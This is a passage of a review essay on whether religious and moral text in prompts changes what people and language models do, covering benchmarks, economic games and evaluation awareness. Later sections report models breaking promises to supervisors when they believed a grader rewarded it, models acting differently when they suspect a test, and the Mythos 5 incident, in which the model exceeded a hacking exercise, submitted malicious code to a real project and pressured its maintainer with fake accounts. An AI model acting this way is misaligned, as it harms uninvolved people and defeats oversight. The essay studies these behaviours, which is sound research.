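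Plante, Lopez and Joseph (2026) randomly assigned 334 people to watch one of four 90-second videos: a religious version of the Good Samaritan parable, a secular version, advice on making money, or a field of swaying wheat. Their abstract reports that people who identified with a faith scored higher on compassion and sacredness than people who did not. Participants brought that difference with them to the study. Comparing the videos would show whether the parable had an effect, and the abstract reports no advantage for it.

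| Study | Religious people compared with others | Effect of the religious prime |
|---|---|---|
| Shariff and Norenzayan, 2007 | No clear difference in giving without the prime | More giving |
| Billingsley and colleagues, 2018 | Gave more | None detected for the word puzzle |
| Jackson and Gray | Slightly more likely to keep an unfair profit | None detected |
| Plante and colleagues | Higher scores on compassion | None reported in the abstract |

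### When is a moderator a prediction?

Belief in God has a better claim than most to be a real moderator. The watcher explanation implies that religious primes should affect believers but not atheists, and this could have been worked out before any experiment was run. The prediction can also fail, and it did in the first experiment of 2007. Atheists responded to the primes in that experiment, though not in the second.

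But neither a rise among atheists nor the lack of one counts against priming itself if each result supports a different account of priming and the researchers allow that both accounts may be right.

Failed replications prompt the same sort of adjustment. One suggestion was that participants in the 2015 replication were already too generous, but experiments by Billingsley and colleagues did not support it. A defender could still say that the puzzle works only on believers with a punishing God, only in Canada, or only when a real person is waiting in the next room. Any of these might be true, but each narrows the claim, and a prime that works only under conditions nobody can name in advance is of little use to someone who wants to change behaviour.

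Looking for moderators after the fact also produces false ones. If a prime has no effect on anybody and researchers test ten unrelated moderators, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one will look significant is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

With dozens of possible moderators in the literature (age, country, denomination, the recipient's religion, the wording of the prime), some will look convincing by chance. The obvious remedy is a second study that specifies the moderator in advance and has enough participants to test the difference between groups. Consistent results across many laboratories, as in the Ten Commandments replication, also make hidden local moderators less plausible.

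Pasek and colleagues handled the problem better than most. They say they disagreed beforehand about whether thinking about God would increase giving only to people of the same religion or to outsiders too, so the main result could not have contradicted a shared prediction. But they also tested several specific predictions that could have failed. They thought the benefit might be limited to people of the same religion where conflict was intense, or among participants who felt threatened by outsiders. It might extend further among participants who saw outsiders as similar to themselves, or in religions that seek converts. None of these moderators had the predicted effect on giving to outsiders. The increase in giving was smaller overall in Israel and the West Bank, but there too the researchers found no evidence that it favoured people of the participant's own religion.

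## Does religious text in the prompt change what language models do?

Drexel's claim that scripture improves a model's moral reasoning rests on working papers that Tim Hwang's Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence published in 2026. Hwang described the basic experiment in an interview that May, *Tim Hwang on The Pope's Encyclical, Aquinas on AI Cognition, VirtueBench* (2026). The Bible tells believers to keep a psalm on their lips, so the institute put only psalms into a model's context and then gave it moral dilemmas. The model's scores rose, and Hwang called the improvement statistically significant but gave no figures.

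Hwang also thinks religion might work better than the alternatives. When the interviewer suggested that training data contain more Enlightenment liberalism than Christianity, he replied that each side should bring its best methods and see whose models score higher. That is a fair test, but a gain after a psalm supports his case only if a secular text of similar length and moral content produces a smaller gain. In Shariff and Norenzayan's second experiment, "police" and "court" did about as well as "God" and "prophet".

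### How VirtueBench builds a temptation

The institute's test, VirtueBench, covers the four cardinal virtues: prudence, justice, courage and temperance. Most of what follows about the institute's papers comes from Kadous and colleagues, who summarise them briefly as the closest earlier work to their own. In a VirtueBench scenario, the model is the person who has to decide. The virtuous option costs that person something, and the other option comes with a rationalisation. An invented scenario for courage might read:

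- You are an engineer, and you discover that a colleague faked the safety inspection of a footbridge.
- Option A: you report it today and will probably lose your job.
- Option B: you wait for the next inspection in the spring, because the bridge has stood for forty years and your children depend on your salary.

The excuse in option B makes the test harder. Nearly any model would say yes if a researcher asked only whether engineers should report faked inspections. Hwang found that models that could identify the virtuous act in the abstract chose it far less often when the alternative came with an excuse. Successive generations of models did worst on courage. A second version, *VirtueBench 2* (the institute's Working Paper No. 11), classifies the temptations using the writings of the Church Fathers, the theologians of early Christianity. It uses five kinds of temptation, according to *JaleesBench*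 (Kadous and Olsen, 2026).

The design does not test whether a model that picks option A in a hypothetical scenario would act that way with something at stake. But a prime could still increase the number of virtuous choices, because the models do not already make them every time.

### Why would psalms help only the larger models?

In *The parable of the sower* (No. 8), Hwang reported that scripture in the context raised VirtueBench scores in larger models but not in smaller ones. Kadous and colleagues summarise the direction of the result but not the models, the number of runs, the control text or the size of the gain, so readers cannot judge from their summary whether the effect is large or specific to scripture.

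Model size is a moderator here, as belief in God was in the human experiments. As with belief, a significant gain in large models but not in small ones does not show that size matters unless the difference between the two gains is also significant.

Significance is also easier to reach with a model than with people, because a researcher can run the same scenario thousands of times. More runs give a better estimate of how the model responds to those particular scenarios, but they don't show how it would respond to others. Suppose there are n scenarios, each run k times with the psalm and k times without it. If the true gain varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of σ, and the difference between a single pair of runs varies around that gain with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the average gain is

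√(σ²/n + τ²/(nk))

Extra runs shrink only the second term. With 50 scenarios, 20 pairs of runs for each, σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.045. A researcher who treated the 1,000 pairs as 1,000 independent scenarios would calculate 0.018. An average gain of 5 percentage points would then look highly significant, at 2.7 standard errors above zero, when the correct figure is 1.1. Kadous and colleagues avoid this error in their benchmark by resampling whole scenarios when they calculate their intervals. It is unclear from Hwang's remark in the interview which kind of significance he had in mind.

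If the difference between large and small models is real, one possible explanation is that larger models are better at connecting a psalm with a dilemma. "I will fear no evil", from Psalm 23, is clearly relevant to the engineer's choice, so it should help more with courage than with temperance. Another is that larger models are better at guessing what the tester wants. In that case, a plain note that the questions come from a Christian research institute should work about as well as the psalm. The paper's subtitle refers to "virtue simulation", so Hwang seems wary of saying that the psalms made the models more virtuous.

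Another of Hwang's studies suggests an alternative explanation, that psalms make a model more rigid without improving its moral reasoning. According to an opinion column by John Mac Ghlionn for Blaze Media (2026), Hwang examined a model's internal activity when a prompt began "As a Christian". Whether the question was about lying or about a sofa, the phrase made religious words more likely, along with absolute ones such as "always", "never" and "not". The phrase assigns the model a persona, so it is not a prime. But if psalms also push a model towards "never", they could help it reject an excuse. Prudence scores would help test this explanation, because prudence sometimes requires an exception to a rule. A model that had only become more rigid should do no better on prudence, and perhaps worse.

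The choice of psalms matters too. Many are laments or hymns of praise that give no advice, and these fit the definition of a contextual prime well. Psalm 34 includes the line "Depart from evil, and do good", which is close to an instruction in any test of virtue. Psalm 137 ends by blessing whoever kills the children of Babylon. An average over all 150 psalms would mix these different kinds of text, much as the meta-analyses of human priming mixed primes about God and churches with verses about vengeance.

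### Scripture in a bargaining game

VirtueBench scores a model against a Christian list of virtues after giving it Christian text, so the prime and the standard come from the same tradition. Hwang's *After VirtueBench* (No. 28) instead uses a task with no religious origin, the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Kadous and colleagues report that scripture changed what a model did in this game when it could deliberate before answering, but they don't say in which direction.

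A higher offer would not necessarily mean a more generous model. A purely selfish player with $10 to divide would choose the offer x that maximises

(10 − x) × probability that the other player accepts x

Suppose a model dividing $10 in the ultimatum game estimates that the other player will accept $4 with 90 per cent probability and $5 with 95 per cent probability. Offering $4 earns the model $5.40 on average and offering $5 earns it $4.75, so it offers $4. If a psalm about justice in the prompt lowers the model's estimate for $4 to 60 per cent, that offer earns only $3.60 on average. The model then offers $5, even though it is still maximising its own expected payoff. The dictator game avoids this problem because the other player can't refuse. A researcher who ran both games with the same scripture could see how much of the change remained when refusal was impossible.

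The second player's choices are even harder to interpret. Someone who has read about forgiveness might accept an insulting offer, while someone who has read about justice might refuse it. Either response could be considered Christian, so a researcher has to say beforehand which change would count as an improvement.

Religious words prime people through associations they don't notice, according to the ideomotor account. But if scripture affects a model mainly when it has room to think, the model is probably using the text as a premise. An example from Hwang's interview also suggests this. When the institute gave models an image of the Annunciation, they wrote in their reasoning that they should base their behaviour on the Virgin Mary's, and then did so. The nearest human parallel is asking people to think about what God would want, which raised giving among American evangelicals by about twice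 as much as asking them just to think about God.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues tested secular text in the Ultimatum Game. They gave 17 open-source models standardised personality profiles at five levels, from least to most selfish, and had them play both roles. They collected 400,000 decisions and compared them with data from 4,166 people. A profile that describes the player as selfish nearly specifies the offer, so a shift under it is little evidence of what a psalm does. The profiles could still provide a rough scale for a psalm's effect. For example, a psalm might move offers a tenth as far as the difference between the least and most selfish profiles.

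Results from such games may also depend on the system prompt. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) question how robust the findings are for models that play the dictator game in assigned personas, partly because many of the studies overlook it. The same doubt applies to scripture, because a psalm that raises offers when the system prompt is empty might have no effect when it follows a company's usual instructions. Most people use these models with such instructions in place.

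### Telling the model whom it is advising

FaithfulBench, a benchmark that Kadous and colleagues published in September 2026, is the largest of these studies, but it measures the advice a model gives rather than whether the model itself resists temptation. A user brings the model a dilemma, and the researchers score how well its advice fits the teaching of the user's religion.

The researchers wrote 555 dilemmas across eight traditions, one of them secular and based on Western philosophy. The number per tradition ranged from 36 for Protestants to 140 for Sunni Muslims. Each dilemma comes with texts from the tradition and notes on the direction good advice should take. Five models answered every dilemma under three conditions. In the first, the prompt did not mention the user's religion. In the second, it included one line describing the user as, for example, "a practising Catholic who wants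 to live by their faith". In the third, it included a one-page guide to counselling people of that tradition. The researchers put this text before the user's message, not in the system prompt.

Two language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, each scored every answer on a scale from −1 (advice that goes against the tradition) to +1 (advice that a wise companion of that tradition would endorse). Gemini was also one of the five models tested, which is a reason to have a second judge from another company. Neither judge saw which condition an answer came from. The published scores are averages of the two judges' scores, and no human scored the answers.

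Every conversation went on to include an objection from the user, but the first answers are the best guide to what the added text does on its own. Subtracting the published change under pressure from the published final scores gives these averages:

| Model | Faith unstated | One line | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Inkling | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
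| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The single line raised the average first answer by 0.40, nearly four-fifths of the 0.51 increase produced by the page-long guide.

Kadous and colleagues call the gain from the single line the recognition gap. In their view, the models can already give advice that fits the user's religion, but don't recognise when they should. In one of their examples, a pharmacy technician whose mother had died asked for a monthly budget that included weekly sessions with a medium. She had not said that she was Catholic, and Qwen raised the medium's budget from $150 to $600. Both judges scored the response −1 because the Catechism forbids consulting mediums.

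Another example doesn't fit. A new employee's weekly client meeting clashed with Friday congregational prayer, and he wanted help with praying alone at his desk instead. Inkling correctly explained that the Friday prayer is a separate obligation, so it had evidently identified him as Muslim. It then told him that only he could decide whether missing the prayer was acceptable. Gemini scored this response −1 and Opus −0.5.

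The Sunni part of the benchmark, which Kadous and colleagues took from JaleesBench, has 140 dilemmas. Kadous and Olsen classified 42 of them as specifically Islamic because they involve matters such as ritual prayer, fasting or interest on loans. These dilemmas largely reveal the user's religion even in the "unstated" condition. When the single line still improves the advice, the improvement may come from the statement that the user "wants to live by their faith", which indicates what kind of advice the user wants. Testing a version that gave only the user's religion would separate the effect of that statement from the effect of naming the religion.

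None of the three conditions added secular text to a religious dilemma, but this matters less here than it does for VirtueBench. Almost any solemn passage might make a model choose courage over an excuse, but a sentence about gardening or a page of Seneca seems much less likely to move its advice towards what the Catechism says about mediums. The result is so specific that the length or tone of the added text is unlikely to explain it. That specificity also makes it weak evidence about whether religion makes models more ethical, because advice can fit a religion's teaching perfectly and still strike many people outside that religion as wrong.

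### When the guide contains the answers

The one-page guide is mostly instruction, and it names the usual ways of getting a tradition's advice wrong. The judges also read the guide before scoring, so the model in the third condition received part of the marking scheme.

A failed first attempt at the Protestant dilemmas shows how much the wording of a guide can matter. Kadous and colleagues originally wrote 100 dilemmas for six families of Protestant churches, with one guide for all of them. Models averaged 0.79 on the Lutheran dilemmas but only 0.32 on the Methodist ones. The researchers concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and discarded the set. They then asked 50 pastoral questions from the standpoint of each of seven Protestant traditions, and found that the practical advice was identical for 78 per cent of the questions. The current Protestant section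 uses only questions from that 78 per cent.

The models seem to have followed the guide's content rather than its general religious tone. If the tone had caused the effect, a Lutheran-sounding guide should have helped Methodists nearly as much as Lutherans.

JaleesBench offers a rough comparison between religious sources and explicit guidance. One of its eight systems was Ansari, an assistant for Muslims that runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash and adds its own prompting and a search through Islamic sources. When users didn't state their faith, Ansari scored 0.48 after the user objected, while plain Gemini, without these additions, scored −0.26. When both received the one-page guide, the additions made no detectable difference. Plain Gemini scored 0.70 and Ansari 0.66, a gap well within the margin of error. These scores can't isolate the effect of religious texts, because Ansari's additions also include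 instructions.

In one dilemma the texts made the answer worse, at least by the benchmark's standard. A user wanted to reconcile two estranged siblings by passing on affectionate words that neither had said. Ansari found a genuine Islamic exception that allows well-meant untruths between people in conflict, told the user that the plan was praiseworthy, and wrote the invented messages. Plain Gemini had only the guide, which includes an instruction not to invent quotations, and it suggested truthful messages instead. Kadous and Olsen think Ansari confidently misapplied a real text. People also misapply scripture, and a researcher who adds religious passages to a prompt can't be sure the model will apply them as intended.

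*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) compared three sets of instructions for Christian pastoral advice with no instructions. Across 120 scenarios, 14 models and 8,792 scored answers, structured instructions raised scores by 3.96 points on average, and every model improved. But asking a model to compare perspectives helped only with secondary points of doctrine, on which Christians disagree, and could make answers worse on core beliefs or in urgent pastoral situations. As with the Protestant guide, the religious subject stayed the same and the result depended on what the prompt told the model to do.

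### Secular morality as a prime

Brady's *Philosophy Bench* is the closest secular counterpart to the psalm experiments. It contains 100 workplace dilemmas in which the model can get the best outcome only by breaking a rule. For example, a sales executive might demand confidential customer data before a deadline, or a doctor might want to bypass the protocol to enrol a child in a cancer study. The model works with simulated tools, such as a customer database or a code repository, so the benchmark records what the model does as well as what it says.

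Three judge models then classify the model's action by majority vote as one of several described courses of action. The deontological (duty-based) choice, keeping the rule at the expense of the outcome, scores −1. The consequentialist choice, breaking the rule for the sake of the outcome, scores +1, and a compromise scores 0. A model's average score shows which way it leans. Brady counts refusals and failed attempts separately, without scoring them.

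Brady compared each model's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour under a deontological prime and a consequentialist prime. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that the deontological prime made models much more sceptical of arguments that the end justifies the means, while the consequentialist prime had a weaker effect in the other direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most and also refused more often under either prime.

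So secular moral text can change what models do in a setting where they take actions. But these primes are closer to instructions than psalms are. The Decoder describes them as system prompts that instruct the model to behave in one way or the other. A model that follows more rules after such a prompt may be doing what the developer asked.

The design has an advantage that the psalm experiments could borrow. Two opposed primes act as partial controls for each other, because whatever they have in common, such as making the model notice that it faces a moral question, should push it the same way both times. If D is the change after the deontological prime and C is the change after the consequentialist one, then

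shared effect = (D + C) / 2

specific effect = (C − D) / 2

Suppose D is −0.4 and C is +0.1. The deontological prime may be four times as strong, or any moral text may push the model towards caution by 0.15, with each theory pushing it a further 0.25 in its own direction. The asymmetry that The Decoder reports could therefore mean that models respond more strongly to rules than to outcomes, or only that they become more careful whenever a prompt mentions ethics. A third condition, with a neutral text of the same length in place of the prime, would help distinguish these explanations.

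Refusals complicate the averages further. A model that keeps the rule in 50 dilemmas and breaks it in the other 50 has an average of 0. If, after a prime, it refuses 20 of the tasks in which it used to break the rule and answers the other 80 as before, its average becomes (30 − 50) / 80, or −0.25, so it appears to have become more deontological. Brady also reports a version of the score that multiplies the average by the share of tasks the model didn't refuse or bungle. This reduces the shift to −0.20 but doesn't remove it. For a model like Gemini, which refuses more after either prime, the refusal rate needs to appear beside the score.

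VirtueBench could use opposed primes that both come from the Bible. A researcher might compare psalms about courage with psalms of lament, or passages about mercy with passages about judgement, and include a Stoic text on courage of the same length. If all of these texts raised the courage score equally, the models would be responding to something the texts share, perhaps only their seriousness. Hwang's case would be stronger if the psalms about courage raised the score more than both the laments and the Stoic text.

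## When does a change in a model's answers show a change in its moral behaviour?

Psychologists spent years arguing over whether religious words change what people do. Even one line about the user's faith raised language models' FaithfulBench scores, so the disagreement about models is over what such a change means rather than whether it occurs.

Suppose a model scores higher on a test of virtue after reading a psalm. How far this supports the claim that its moral behaviour has changed depends on how well other explanations predict the same rise:

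odds after the result = odds before × P(rise | behaviour changed) / P(rise | rival explanation)

If a rival explanation predicts the rise equally well, the likelihood ratio is one and the result favours neither explanation, however statistically significant it is. The four serious rival explanations are that the rise depends on how the researcher worded the question, that the model inferred which answer somebody wants, that it detected signs of a test, and that the task measures something other than morality. A real change in moral behaviour should also appear with other wordings, with users who want a different answer, and in tasks where the model acts instead of answering a question.

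### A finding that depended on the wording

In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not reason this way. A utilitarian answer here is the one that saves the most lives. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

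Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four OpenAI models. The original prompt named the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer. With 1,000 requests per model for each dilemma, Himmelreich found the original pattern again, and the reasoning models (o3 and o3-mini) answered yes more often than GPT-4o.

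Himmelreich then sent 100 requests for each of four wordings: the original, one that swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", one that described the scenario in full, and one that asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers.

| Dilemma and model | Original | Order swapped | Described in full | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
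| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to sacrifice one person for five in the trolley problem, but when Himmelreich repeated the test with the original wording, it said no only 17 per cent of the time. Most of its other responses were refusals or gave no clear answer, which Himmelreich attributes to safety training that reacts to requests for advice. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, which the original team had not. Like GPT-4o, it doesn't reason at length, but it said yes every time. Its answers may not reflect a moral view, since it also said yes when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

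The footbridge finding partly held, because the reasoning models endorsed pushing the man more often than GPT-4o did when the prompt described the scene. With the original wording, the reasoning models had mostly refused or said no.

An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so the wordings are not quite equivalent, although Himmelreich treats them as if they were. GPT-4o-mini's jump from 0 to 92 per cent on the footbridge may therefore be a sensible response to a different question. This objection doesn't affect the trolley result, because GPT-4o also reached 100 per cent when the prompt described the scenario and still asked for advice.

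A careful researcher uses the same wording with and without the psalm, so wording alone can't produce a difference between the two sets of answers. But it can determine whether a difference appears. With the original trolley wording, a psalm could raise GPT-4o's "Yes" rate by dozens of points just by making it less likely to refuse. With the full description, the rate is already 100 per cent, so the same psalm would seem to have no effect.

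Sending more requests with the same wording doesn't solve this problem, just as extra runs can't make up for too few scenarios. If the effect of a psalm varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a study with one wording has a standard error of 10 points from this source alone, and using 16 wordings reduces it to 2.5.

A model's answers can also change with the date. GPT-4o's answer to the original trolley prompt was yes 30.3 per cent of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14 per cent of the time on 14 March, although the prompt and the version of the model were the same. That gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model's weights. If a researcher had collected control answers on the first date and psalm answers on the second, the psalm would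 have appeared to make GPT-4o much less utilitarian. Sending both kinds of request in random order on the same day avoids this problem.

### Working out what the user wants

Models may be better than human participants at guessing what an experimenter hopes to see, because developers train them to give users what they ask for.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, had ten models make offers in the ultimatum game. Seven of the ten offered more when the prompt included an added sentence telling them to respond as a human would. Most of those seven already offered more than the people in the human experiment that the study copied, so imitating people accurately would have meant offering less. Polachek and colleagues interpret the increase as sensitivity to wording. The models may also have taken "human" as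 a hint to be kind.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, encountered a subtler form of the problem. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it further on invented documents in which European Union law favoured a particular style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style, an effect they call belief transfer. A psalm might raise virtue scores in the same way, if the model infers that the people it was trained to please endorse the psalm's values.

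Stating a preference openly can also lead a model to act against it. Højmark and colleagues print examples in which models took a preference stated in the prompt for a trap and did the opposite because they thought the evaluator would like that better. They picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. This risk was one reason they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of in the prompt. Researchers who study scripture as a prime can't avoid the problem that way, because the text has to be in the prompt.

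Guessing what the user wants is sometimes appropriate. A model that advises a Catholic has to work out that the user would like Catholic advice, and FaithfulBench rewards it for doing so. Human participants try to guess what an experimenter wants only during the study, but a model has a user in almost every conversation, so its tendency to please the user is part of how it really behaves.

A tendency to please the user is a poor substitute for virtue, because it would also lead a model to help a user conceal a faked safety inspection. A more revealing test would put a psalm before a request from a user who clearly wants that help. If the psalm still made the model more likely to report the faked inspection, a tendency to please the user could hardly explain the change.

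### Suspecting a test

A dilemma with two clear-cut options, preceded by a psalm, doesn't look much like an ordinary message, so a model may recognise that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it, and the evidence for these three differs a great deal.

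Many models seem to recognise when they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with publicly available weights. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference to build a probe, a simple formula that scores how test-like the model's internal state is. In the best layer of every model, the probe scored a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random message from a real user more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

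The models rarely mentioned being tested, though. Another language model searched their outputs for signs of awareness and found none in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs. The probe's scores also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. A researcher therefore cannot rule out that a model recognised a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

The probe may partly detect tidy writing, because benchmark questions differ from users' messages in style as well as topic. But Heidari and colleagues also found that pushing the internal states of four of the models towards the "test" side could make those models mention being tested more often. That would be odd if the probe had picked up only style.

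Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. In some, manipulating a model's awareness of a test changed how safely it behaved or how often it acted covertly. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed reasoning models' answers only slightly, if at all.

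*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a more direct test. The paper found that models' own values biased their answers in a task called Donation Bet, whose prompts include a note about a donation. When each prompt began with a sentence saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour, the bias fell in almost all the models. The paper argues that the original bias was unlikely to come from a suspicion of being tested, because a model that already assumed it was in a test should not have reacted to being told.

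If models treat a dilemma as a test whether or not a psalm comes first, suspicion of being tested can't explain a difference in their answers between the two conditions. If the difference arises because the psalm makes them more suspicious, a plain note about an evaluation should produce much of the same gain, and adding that note to both conditions should shrink the psalm's effect.

### Is a grader like a watching God?

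In the watcher explanation of religious priming, the observer is an unseen God. Language models have a more direct observer in the automated grader that scores their outputs during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Højmark and colleagues asked whether models learn to do what they predict the grader will reward, even when their developers want something else.

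They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late point in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

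| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the models had acted only on what their developers wanted, the differences would have been negative, because the leadership always preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Further training made the model much more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. Neither version was a finished product, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used.

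These results also show something like a priming effect. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its previous level, even the set in which the grader rewarded finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents simply made honesty more prominent. If so, they worked as a moral reminder regardless of what they said about rewards, although they reached the model through training rather than a prompt.

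A grader resembles a watching God in that behaviour depends on a belief about an observer, which may be false. But believers generally think God approves of honesty and generosity, so a reminder of God should push them towards both. A grader rewards whatever its designers programmed it to reward. The late version of o3 broke its promise most often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so believing it was watched made it less honest in that case.

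Believers also think God is always watching, so someone who behaves well for that reason should behave the same way in an empty room. This is why Shariff and Norenzayan could look for an effect among people who left their coins anonymously. A model that behaves well for a grader may pass every test and still misbehave in ordinary use if it decides that no grader is present. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model guided by graders then has nothing to hold it to what its developers intended.

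Finally, training rewarded a model's sensitivity to graders. The model received scores that changed its weights, whereas a participant in a priming experiment needs only to believe in a watchful God. There is therefore less reason to expect a short religious text to produce a similar sensitivity in a model.

### What does a generous offer measure?

Economic games seem to avoid some of these problems because they record an amount of money instead of an opinion, but a player can give a generous amount for selfish or confused reasons.

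In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose splits in the ultimatum game, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. People typically offer 40 to 50 per cent. The models' average offers ranged from 7.5 per cent (GPT-5 mini) to 68 per cent (a small version of Meta's Llama). The models mostly explained fairness as a way to avoid refusal, so even offers above half may not show altruism. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to make acceptance as likely as possible.

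In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig write that these offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". They are more careful in their fuller text, where they warn that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show what produced its offer. The caution is justified, because fear of refusal can't justify a $9 offer. That offer earns at most $1, while an even split earns more on average if the other player accepts it more than one time in five.

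The models' choices when deciding whether to accept an offer also fit badly with a simple fear of refusal. By Araujo and Uhlig's estimates, the larger Llama model would accept as little as about 10 per cent of $10 on average. Yet it offered about 92 per cent when it played for itself against another AI, and recommended offering only about 20 per cent when it advised a human. Neither a steady concern for others nor a competent attempt to make money explains the 92 per cent offer.

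If models make generous offers in the ultimatum game to avoid refusal, they should give less in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. Polachek and colleagues had each of ten models play both games 150 times under every combination of five stakes and two levels of starting wealth. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and in the ultimatum game it reasoned openly about how little it could offer without being refused.

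The other five gave more when refusal was impossible. Fear of refusal can't explain that, and Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to grasp the difference between the games. They suggest that some models default to socially desirable answers because their training text often praises fairness. The two studies used largely different models, so each interpretation may be right for the models in its own study.

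This makes it harder to interpret a change in a model's offers after it reads scripture. In a model like DeepSeek-R1, a higher ultimatum offer might mean that the text made refusal seem more likely to the model. In a model that can't tell the games apart, the same increase might come from a stronger association between religious language and sharing. A researcher has to run both games without the scripture first to learn which kind of model it is.

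The model also has no money to lose in either game, whereas a person who leaves $5 for a stranger goes home with $5 less. The model's answer may still predict how it would divide a company's real money, but a researcher would need to test that separately.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts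 to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During its attack, Mythos 5 described the people it had targeted as simulated. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet connection. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its earlier progress, which is the usual way to keep a long task within a model's context. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary just before the attack, implying or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

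After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed.

The edits resemble contextual primes because they gave the model facts without telling it what to do. They changed its moral judgement but not its conduct. A researcher who only asked the model questions would have concluded that four sentences were enough to correct it.

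An instruction had a much larger effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but it is clearly well below 100. So text in the context did influence what Mythos 5 did, but that text was an instruction.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. The experiment also compares a short answer with a long and difficult task, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over less well to such tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence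 for this is indirect and that hacking exercises may not represent other situations. In Brady's workplace dilemmas, for example, moral system prompts did change what models did with simulated tools, although those prompts were also close to instructions.

Even a record of a model's actions needs interpreting. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack an easier target. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and the researchers could not tell whether those models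 had improved or had recognised the test. Mythos 5 suspected a test in only 2 per cent of runs.

### The case for and against moral benchmarks

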